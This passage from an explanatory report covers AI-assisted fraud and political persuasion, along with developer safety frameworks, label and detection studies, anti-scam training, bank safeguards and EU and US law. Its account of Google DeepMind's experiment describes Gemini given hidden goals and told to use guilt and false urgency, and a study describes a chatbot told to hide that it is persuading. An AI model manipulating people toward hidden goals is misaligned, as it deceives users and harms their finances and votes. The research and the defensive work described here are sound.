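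Fraudsters can also spread their work over many accounts, or over several companies' models, so no company sees the whole pattern. A campaign volunteer rehearsing arguments with a model looks just like a student preparing for a debate. Examining an account's history also requires storing and analysing private conversations, including ones about an illness or a divorce.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company found a criminal using Claude to steal organisations' data and demand ransoms. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and gave technical clues to partners. Developers also get information from outside, as when public reporting and private exchanges with other organisations helped Anthropic find many accounts belonging to North Koreans working for technology companies under false identities.

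A banned user can come back under another name or use someone else's account. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI access keys from a company's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Telling the police helps only if they can reach the offender. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of those behind romance-baiting. A ban therefore mostly delays a syndicate. It's hard to judge how much these measures achieve, because developers can't count the cases they missed.

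### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards a model needs before release. If a framework leaves out persuasion, a very persuasive model can be released without special safeguards, though the ordinary rules still apply.

OpenAI originally tracked four risks in its framework: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; models acting autonomously; and persuasion. It removed persuasion in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

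OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where media came from. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

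OpenAI's reasoning is fairly convincing for fraud, given its own definition of severe harm. Even the total losses reported to the FBI for 2025 fall far below the threshold, and romance-baiting predates ChatGPT. The criteria suit elections less well. If a covert campaign swung an election, the harm might be irreversible, but it would have no death toll or agreed monetary value.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps this level but still describes it as exploratory. The company also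 introduced lower thresholds for some other risks, to catch significant dangers sooner, but not for manipulation.

If a model reached the critical level, Google DeepMind would choose from safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring and identity checks for users. It would release the model once an internal body judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement can depend on competitors, because the company may decide its own model adds little risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already available. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this reliance on internal judgement and the limited accountability to outsiders.

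Google DeepMind also argues against very costly security for such a model, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's reasoning is similar, though the two companies made opposite decisions about whether to list the risk.

Anthropic's main safety policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the current version took effect in July. According to Anthropic, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of AI research, but not persuasion. Harmful manipulation is among the risks the company assesses under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law on catastrophic risks from AI.

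### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiment

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation by running experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two dietary supplements. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either discussed the subject with Gemini or read cards that favoured one side.

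Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the risky fund. For one group, it was instructed to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For another, it was given the goal and told only not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The table shows what percentage of people who had first leaned away from the side that Gemini or the cards favoured changed sides.

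| Subject | Cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, and instructing it to manipulate made no clear difference to how many people changed sides. Yet in the policy conversations, that instruction raised the share of Gemini's messages containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. A filter for manipulative wording would therefore miss much of Gemini's influence. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, though Gemini may have used these tactics when people resisted.

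Manipulative tactics are hard to count. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to count them, and it matched human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of hard examples.

The comparison with the cards doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden goal, because talking to a chatbot differs from reading cards in other ways too. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have helped people understand the details of the investments. The supplement cards were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini repetitive when it discussed supplements.

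Participants could also put a bonus of about a dollar into the investment strategy they had chosen. Among those who had read the cards, 52% invested some of it, compared with 60% and 62% of the two Gemini groups. Investing money is closer to falling for fraud than changing an opinion is, but the participants were risking very little and thought they were testing an investment platform for researchers. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

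In the policy conversations, people rated Gemini between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective perspective, even though it argued for one side throughout.

Results from one country may not apply in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. The studies also didn't cover romance, companionship or AI that helps a human persuader, so their results are more relevant to a campaign's chatbot than to romance-baiting. Google DeepMind has published its materials so that other developers can run the same tests, and King says the company plans to study audio, video and images next.

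### Training models to stay accurate

Developers could train their models to stay accurate even when a user asks for a one-sided argument. For example, during post-training, a second model could check the claims in each reply, and the developer could reward the first model for replies that pass.

Training AI models to be accurate would do little harm to honest campaigns. In the Science experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims didn't make the AI more persuasive, and one kind of training improved accuracy without measurably reducing persuasiveness. But none of these experiments was designed to test accuracy training as a defence against misuse, so its benefits are still a prediction.

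For the same reason, accuracy training would do little to stop persuasion. Gemini changed many people's minds despite being instructed not to deceive them. An accurate bot could still mislead the nurse by leaving out the candidate's vote to close a ward. A developer could train the model to mention such facts unprompted, but that would make it a poor advocate, and campaigns would look for another supplier. Accuracy training would mainly protect voters from false claims, which is worthwhile because people are bad at noticing them.

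It would do less for the widower. A model has no way to check whether the woman he is writing to made money last month, and a message about soup contains no claim worth checking. Training models never to speak as an invented person would stop them from playing her, but it would also stop them from playing characters for novelists, game designers and people who want to rehearse a difficult conversation. It also wouldn't stop a human fraudster from using a model just to translate messages.

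### Limiting political persuasion by default

A stronger proposal is that models should not try to change people's political views unless the developer has approved that use. A model could still explain a policy, compare the arguments or make the best case for one side if the reader asked for it. The limit would apply to anyone instructing the model to persuade other people. This would address hidden goals like those in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, where participants thought they were only learning about a subject.

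The main objection is that limits also block legitimate advocacy. A ban on campaigning with AI, like OpenAI's, most hurts outsiders such as Ace Parsi in West Virginia, because rich campaigns can hire people to do the same work. It also leaves a private company to decide what counts as political, such as whether a charity's petition against child poverty does.

Requiring approval would answer much of this objection, because a campaign could identify itself to the developer and to voters, and then use the model openly. Developers already consider similar arrangements for other risks. OpenAI lists access for trusted users among its possible safeguards, and Google DeepMind lists identity checks.

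Approval has drawbacks. A dissident in a dictatorship may not be able to give their name safely, and a careful impostor might pass the check. For example, the Russian group that ran a research institute in Latin America had a plausible organisation and real local employees. Approval still seems better than a complete ban, because it would make covert persuasion harder without taking the tool away from honest campaigns. But it would hardly affect people who ask a model for arguments and then use them in their own conversations, which developers could prevent only by making models refuse to discuss politics at all.

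### Models that anyone can download

Accuracy training and default limits depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer can't monitor their use or cut off their access. Google DeepMind warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may let people remove its safeguards. The Science experiments showed that even a small open model can become highly persuasive with further training.

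Safeguards can be useful even if they don't stop everyone. Scam compounds have relied on ChatGPT even though capable open models were already available, so convenience evidently matters to fraudsters. But they may simply have had little reason to switch, and some probably would if OpenAI made their work harder. Setting up an open model takes equipment and some skill, which might deter a lone fraudster, but a syndicate could have one specialist do it for hundreds of workers.

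Developers of open models can make them accurate and limit what they do before release, but users can undo this with further training. Google DeepMind accepts that some of its safeguards will greatly benefit society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. A single developer that releases a capable model without such safeguards could undermine those of other developers.

Political campaigns have more reason than fraudsters to follow a developer's rules, even when an unrestricted model is available. A candidate needs the public's trust, and a newspaper story about her campaign using a bot to deceive voters could easily lose her more votes than she gained by using it.

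## Can warnings, training and checks protect the person targeted?

Developers can't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer, so the people being persuaded have to provide some of the protection themselves. Labels and lessons in spotting fakes depend on people noticing the label or the fake, while training depends on their resisting a trick or an argument. Calling back on a known number requires only that they check a claim through a channel the persuader doesn't control.

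### Labels

The EU now requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a stated position, persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade.

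Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and 13.1 points among those who saw the label, but by only 6.3 points among those who saw the instructions. These figures are not adjusted for any change that an unrelated chat might have produced.

People learned almost nothing new from the label. In all three groups, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. An earlier experiment tested labels on readers who couldn't be sure who had written a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and attributed it to an AI, a human expert or nobody. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made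 no detectable difference.

Some evidence, however, suggests that labelling messages as AI-written can reduce their influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes studies in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But such judgements are a poor guide to whether a message changes opinions. In another of these studies, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. A label may matter more for advice, because a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it but has to trust an adviser.

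People who had seen the chatbot's instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the notice caused these effects. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would make most people wary, so a notice from a campaign that gave no such orders might have a smaller effect. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, but the nurse could read the notice and close the chat.

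Notices of this kind depend on an honest sender. A fraudster would leave the notice out or lie in it.

### Telling AI from human

People are bad at recognising unlabelled AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly identified AI-written descriptions of people 50–52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that readers couldn't distinguish human news text from that of any of six models, including small ones that anyone can download.

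Conversation doesn't seem to make a language model much easier to detect. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges chatted in Finnish and tried to tell a language model from a person. In 36 games, they were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, although the researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to reveal the model.

Experience with language models can make people much better at recognising AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people who often write with these models to judge whether 300 articles were AI-written. The majority verdict of five of them was wrong about only one article. But they knew what to look for and had whole articles to judge, and a short text message offers far fewer clues.

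Even the ability to recognize AI-written text perfectly would be of limited use against fraud, because many honest people polish their messages with ChatGPT and scammers can write their own. Readers may also be using the wrong clues. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of AI-written content 58.6% of the time when it was fake, but only 44.6% of the time when it was truthful.

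The same problem affects voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard 16 short openings of scam calls, half of them spoken by an AI. They correctly identified the speaker as human or AI 37.5% of the time, and most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The study used only two human speakers, so the low score may partly reflect those two voices. But all 16 clips were scams, so recognising a human voice would not have made a listener any safer.

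Knowing the speaker may help less than people expect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that close friends and partners might do better, since they know the voice much more thoroughly.

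### Learning to resist

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model to learn how developers train one. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. A score shows how their training is going. Some of the examples contain stereotypes, manipulation or emotional appeals.

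About half of the 274 Americans in the experiment played the game, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another, meant to resemble a fraudster, tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause. The third recommended hotels and promoted certain "featured" ones. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

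| What the AI wanted | After the video | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| A charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Booking of a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and the type of persuader, Fan and colleagues estimated that the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 66%, so the true effect could be very small. None of the three results was statistically significant on its own. In the fraud-like scenario, 11 of 34 people agreed to pay after the video and 11 of 42 after the game, which is consistent with the game lowering the share who agreed by as much as 27 percentage points or raising it by as much as 14.

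Participants also knew that they wouldn't lose real money, and nobody tested them again. The game raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but this didn't explain why they were harder to persuade. Perhaps the examples of manipulation put them on their guard. The lower rate of charity donations suggests that the game may make people resist honest requests too, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. However, players rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than the video group did.

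Inoculation targets the tricks more directly, by showing people weakened examples in advance and explaining how each works. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a phone game in which players respond to staged scams and then learn which tactics the scammer used, such as false urgency or small requests that gradually grow. They randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play it, to study ordinary scam-awareness videos and tips, or to play an unrelated game. Participants then judged ten staged situations, five of them scams and five honest.

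People who played ShieldUp! recognised more scams than people given awareness material or an unrelated game, and their improvement was still present 21 days later. Both ShieldUp! and the awareness material also made people more suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback and discounts, but this had worn off by the follow-up. The researchers did not contact the unrelated-game group again, so some of the lasting improvement could have come from taking the test several times.

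Recognising a scam in a test is also easier than recognising one run by someone who has befriended you. In *ImmuniFraug* (2026), undergraduates practised against a simulated scammer that adapted to their replies. One theme in their feedback was how hard it was to escape once they were engaged.

Reminders seem to make training last longer. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes an experiment in which a short video or text made people less interested in fraudulent investments. The effect faded, but it lasted at least six months if people received a reminder after three. In another experiment the paper describes, volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims with a warning, and researchers tried a mock fraud on them two or four weeks later. A warning about that exact fraud lost some of its effect over time, while a warning about a different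 fraud apparently did not.

The best evidence on real behaviour comes from postal fraud. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, worked with the US Postal Inspection Service to test warnings in a trial of 2,253 people who had already fallen for a scam by post. Over the next four months, the share who responded to another scam was 5 percentage points lower among those who received warnings than among the rest. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, report that a single letter reduced the rate by 8.6%, and the letter plus five more mailings by 22.4%. Inspectors had intercepted replies to scammers and could match the return addresses, so the researchers didn't have to rely on victims' memories.

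A general campaign can't tell each person that they have already paid a scammer, as a letter to known victims can. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a warning to customers over 40 through its online banking site, advising them to hang up on anyone who asked for their login details and to call the bank. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers and found no evidence that the message reduced fraud, though they could have missed a modest effect. In 149 of the 247 cases, fraudsters stole login details by telephone, as the message had described. Many customers may never have read the message. One of the bank's fraud experts thought it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

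### Checking by another route

A perfect clone of a grandson's voice can fool his grandfather, but the grandfather can check the call by hanging up and dialing a number he already has for his grandson. The fraudster could pass this check only by also controlling the grandson's phone. The grandfather shouldn't use a number the caller gives him or return the call from the phone's call list, since fraudsters can fake the number that appears there.

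A family code word, like a call-back, can expose a caller who is using a cloned voice. Someone who cloned a grandson's voice from a recording wouldn't know the word the family agreed on. The word has to stay out of text messages and social media, and the grandfather has to remember to ask for it while he is frightened. The case for code words and call-backs rests more on this logic than on trials, but better voice clones don't weaken it.

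The widower has a harder problem. He has no old number for his friend because she never existed, and calling her only reaches the scammers again. A video call proves little when scam workers have face-swapping software. He can check the investment, though, by asking his bank or the financial regulator about the trading site, using contact details he finds himself. He can also ask his daughter, who hasn't spent two months growing fond of the sender, though she may be no better than he is at spotting fraud.

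The nurse can check a campaign's chatbot by looking up the candidate's voting record. The record would show that the candidate voted to close a hospital ward, which the chatbot left out.

### Warnings and delays at the bank

Most of these frauds end with a payment, so a bank can interrupt them without knowing whether the victim's friend is real. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested versions of a simulated banking app on 8,958 British adults. Each participant faced three payment requests, one of them fraudulent. Some versions had prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank, and some showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky.

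| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Honest payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Usual warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Usual warnings and new buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings for risky payments and new buttons | 4% | 50% |

Targeting the warnings without adding the buttons did not significantly reduce fraud, but it raised the share of honest payments by 8 percentage points. Warnings that stressed how much the customer could lose reduced fraud by only 18%, and their effect had disappeared by the third payment, while the buttons kept working. The buttons may help people who are already suspicious but don't know how to back out, though the experiment can't show whether cancelling, waiting or calling the bank mattered most.

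The researchers had told participants that some requests might not be legitimate, which probably made them more cautious than ordinary customers. The researchers therefore think the app would interfere less with honest payments in real use. The fraudulent requests involved a kitchen bill, a laptop and a tax demand, so the results may not apply to a victim who trusts the person he is paying.

Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the UK payments regulator, also favours fewer, better-targeted warnings, because people get used to clicking through them. National Australia Bank has reported that, over six months, customers abandoned payments worth more than $195 million after receiving real-time alerts, according to BioCatch's *Scam prevention its about the journey and the destination*. Without a comparison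 group, we can't tell how many of those payments were fraudulent, or how many customers later paid another way.

UK banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate, a power they have had since 30 October 2024 (EMM Legal, *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time*, 2024). The government's announcement, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, mentions romance scams as one reason for the change. When a fraudster fakes an emergency by posing as a grandson, a delay removes the pressure almost completely, because the real grandson will usually have called by then. A delay does less against romance baiting, because a fraudster who has spent two months on a victim can spend three more days reassuring them. But it does give bank staff time to talk to the victim.

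### AI on the target's side

Software can screen calls and messages for signs of fraud, but how well it works depends heavily on the type of scam. In a test by Gressel and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax-scam conversations and only 0.4% of ordinary chats, but it missed almost all the romance-baiting conversations.

As with developers' checks on accounts, even the excellent result on tax scams would produce mostly false alarms if scams were rare. Let *r* be the share of conversations that are scams, *h* the share of scams that a detector flags, and *f* the share of honest conversations it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is then

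*r* × *h* ÷ (*r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

The table compares how the filter and a person listening for cloned voices would perform in 100,000 conversations. It uses an invented scam rate of one in 1,000, so 100 of the conversations are scams. The listener's accuracy comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), the preprint of the study by Barrington and colleagues, in which people recognised 60.8% of clones and mistook 32.6% of real voices for AI.

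| Detector | Scams flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, tax scams | 98 | 400 | 1 in 5 |
| Human listener, cloned voices | 61 | 32,567 | 1 in 535 |

Four out of five of the filter's alarms would be false, and anyone who judged callers by listening to them would suspect a third of the honest ones. The filter would do much better if it checked only conversations in which someone asks for money. If one in 20 of those were a scam, about 93% of its alarms would be correct.

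How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If it only prompts the grandfather to call his grandson back, four unnecessary calls are worth making to catch one scam. But if the bank blocks the payment each time, four honest customers can't pay their bills for every fraud it stops.

A chatbot could also help by talking the target out of a false belief, as Costello and colleagues' chatbot did with conspiracy theories. It could go through the trading site's claims with the widower and explain why a small early withdrawal proves nothing. But the people in that experiment had agreed to discuss their beliefs, while he would first have to doubt his friend enough to ask, and he would be hearing her side every day.

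## What do laws forbid, and who pays for the loss?

A worker who poses as the widower's friend to get his savings commits fraud under existing law, whether she writes the messages herself or copies them from ChatGPT. Recent rules mostly deal with manipulation that may fall short of fraud, with telling people when they are talking to a machine, and with who bears the loss when nobody can recover the money from the thief.

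### The EU's ban on manipulation

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern persuasion, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative or deceptive techniques used on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. They apply to companies that supply an AI system and to those who use it. Authorities can fine an offending company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

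The European Commission explains how it interprets these bans in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission favours interpreting the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to prove something about the technique, the distortion of behaviour and the harm.

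The ban applies only if the AI uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works below awareness, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. A purposefully manipulative one aims to undermine a person's free choice, often by exploiting biases or weaknesses. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information, and the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that runs a scam by imitating the voice of a friend or relative. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a model can learn such tactics from its training data. It also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which puts the law closer to Barnhill's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

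The technique must also distort behaviour "materially". Its purpose or effect must be to substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have. Authorities only have to show that this effect is likely. They normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test borrowed from consumer law, but they can consider a particular individual if the manipulation was tailored to that person.

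Finally, the distorted decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person or someone else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. There must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, whatever technique it uses. The regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the Commission assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include scams that exploit older people's reduced mental capacity. Loneliness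 doesn't qualify, because anyone can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) may cover AI that exploits it. The fraudsters chose the widower for his savings and his loneliness, so Article 5(1)(a) fits his case better.

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to an AI that romances the widower and to the campaign bot that doesn't tell the nurse that the candidate voted to close a ward.

| What a regulator must show | The widower | The nurse |
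|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive, since his friend does not exist | Doubtful, if the bot is open about its purpose |
| Material distortion | He invests savings he would have kept | Possible, if the omission changes her vote |
| Significant harm | He loses his savings | Hard to show |

The nurse might still be able to show that the bot's technique was manipulative, because it left out the vote. The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people relevant and accurate information. It also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

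The need to prove harm is the bigger obstacle. Voting for a candidate she would otherwise have rejected doesn't injure the nurse or cost her money. The Commission accepts that harm to society can add to harm to individuals, but it still expects material and significant effects on individuals. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover even a campaign bot that lied to her, unless a regulator could show a more concrete injury.

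The widower's case meets every condition if an AI talks to him. If a human worker uses ChatGPT only to translate, it is less clear that the case qualifies, because the worker may be the one deceiving him. Even if the case does qualify, a gang in Myanmar is unlikely to pay a European fine.

The ban may have more effect on developers. The Commission expects them to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to forbid banned uses in their terms of service. But it warns that detecting misuse shouldn't become general monitoring of customers. This could limit how far developers examine whole accounts, which is one of the more promising ways to find romance-baiting.

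### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to design their bots so that people know by the start of the conversation that they are talking to an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, so a campaign that builds its own bot is a provider. The duty also covers bots built on open models, and providers based outside the EU if their systems are on the EU market. No notice is needed if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to an AI.

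The duty to disclose AI use has a large gap when a human sends the messages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) excludes AI-written replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation. This describes a scam compound worker or a campaign volunteer who pastes in ChatGPT's drafts. The workers on the fake dating apps, who tapped one of three suggested replies, are a harder case. The Commission says that the possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose, so a company would have to show that its workers actually checked the messages.

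The European Commission also expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as handling correspondence, to disclose whom they are acting for. If a campaign's texting bot counts as an agent, it would have to name the campaign. That could help the nurse more than a label that only identifies the bot as AI. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, such a label didn't reduce persuasion, but showing people the chatbot's instructions did, which Article 50(1) doesn't require.

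Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose its use when they make a deepfake or publish AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The articles that the Iranian operation polished with ChatGPT and placed in real news outlets might well qualify for this exemption. Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity does not have to label it.

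Under Article 50(2), providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. A July 2026 amendment, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, extended the deadline for some systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August. The amendment did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

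It also changed who enforces the rules. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office now supervises systems when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as with ChatGPT. A small firm's campaign bot that runs on another company's model would therefore be supervised mainly by national authorities.

### Political advertising in Europe

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that political advertisements must carry a label showing, among other things, who paid for them, how much they cost and whether the sponsor targeted a particular audience. The Commission launched a pilot version of a public archive of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026.

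The regulation's limits on targeting are stricter than its labelling rules. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), a campaign can use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person agreed separately to this use. The campaign can't build profiles from sensitive data, which in EU law includes political opinions. It must also tell recipients why they were chosen and whether AI was used to target them.

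These rules restrict the more valuable use of personal data, choosing whom to approach. A campaign couldn't buy the nurse's data from a broker and use it to target her with an online advertisement. The regulation covers paid messages on behalf of political actors in any medium, which seems broad enough to include a commercial texting bot, although it was written mainly with conventional advertisements in mind.

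Meta and Google responded by announcing that they would stop selling political advertisements in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. Such advertisements still appeared. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) describes a Facebook page called "Kutyakalandok", which ran 121 paid political advertisements in the seven weeks to 10 April 2026, shortly before Hungary's parliamentary election. They promoted five AI-generated videos, and they ran even though Meta classified all 121 as political.

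Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that the companies' withdrawal from political advertising hurt mainstream parties, which had relied more on paid advertising, and helped far-right parties, whose unpaid posts spread further. The group supports transparency rules and objects mainly to this side effect. Its argument is plausible, but a party's success after the rules changed doesn't show that the rules caused it. Covert operations lose less than honest campaigns when platforms stop selling political advertisements, because they can keep using fake accounts.

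### The New Hampshire robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of homes received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told voters to skip the primary and save their vote for November, although people can vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had arranged the calls. The rival's campaign denied any involvement. A street magician told reporters that Kramer had hired him to make the recording with AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer said he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

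The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the US, acted within weeks. On 8 February 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a law restricting automated calls. The FCC (2024) announced that AI-generated voices in robocalls were now illegal, but Wiley Rein's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* points out that the ruling puts them under the same rules as other artificial or recorded voices. Telemarketers, for example, can use them with the written consent of the person they call.

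The ruling also covers live calls in which a person speaks through a cloned voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to imitate a grandson may therefore break this law as well as the law against fraud. The FCC expected the ruling to help state attorneys general, who can now pursue the call itself without proving that anyone lost money.

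Punishing Kramer was harder. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC (2024) had proposed his fine in May for faking the caller ID to show the number of a prominent local Democrat, which would have been just as illegal if a human impressionist had voiced the calls.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that his lawyers argued the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary. Kramer said he wouldn't pay the FCC's fine.

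In a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, a federal court later found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws. It awarded the voters damages and permanently barred him from making similar calls. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge ruled without hearing a defence. The League called the ruling a critical precedent, but a future defendant may well contest points that Kramer did not.

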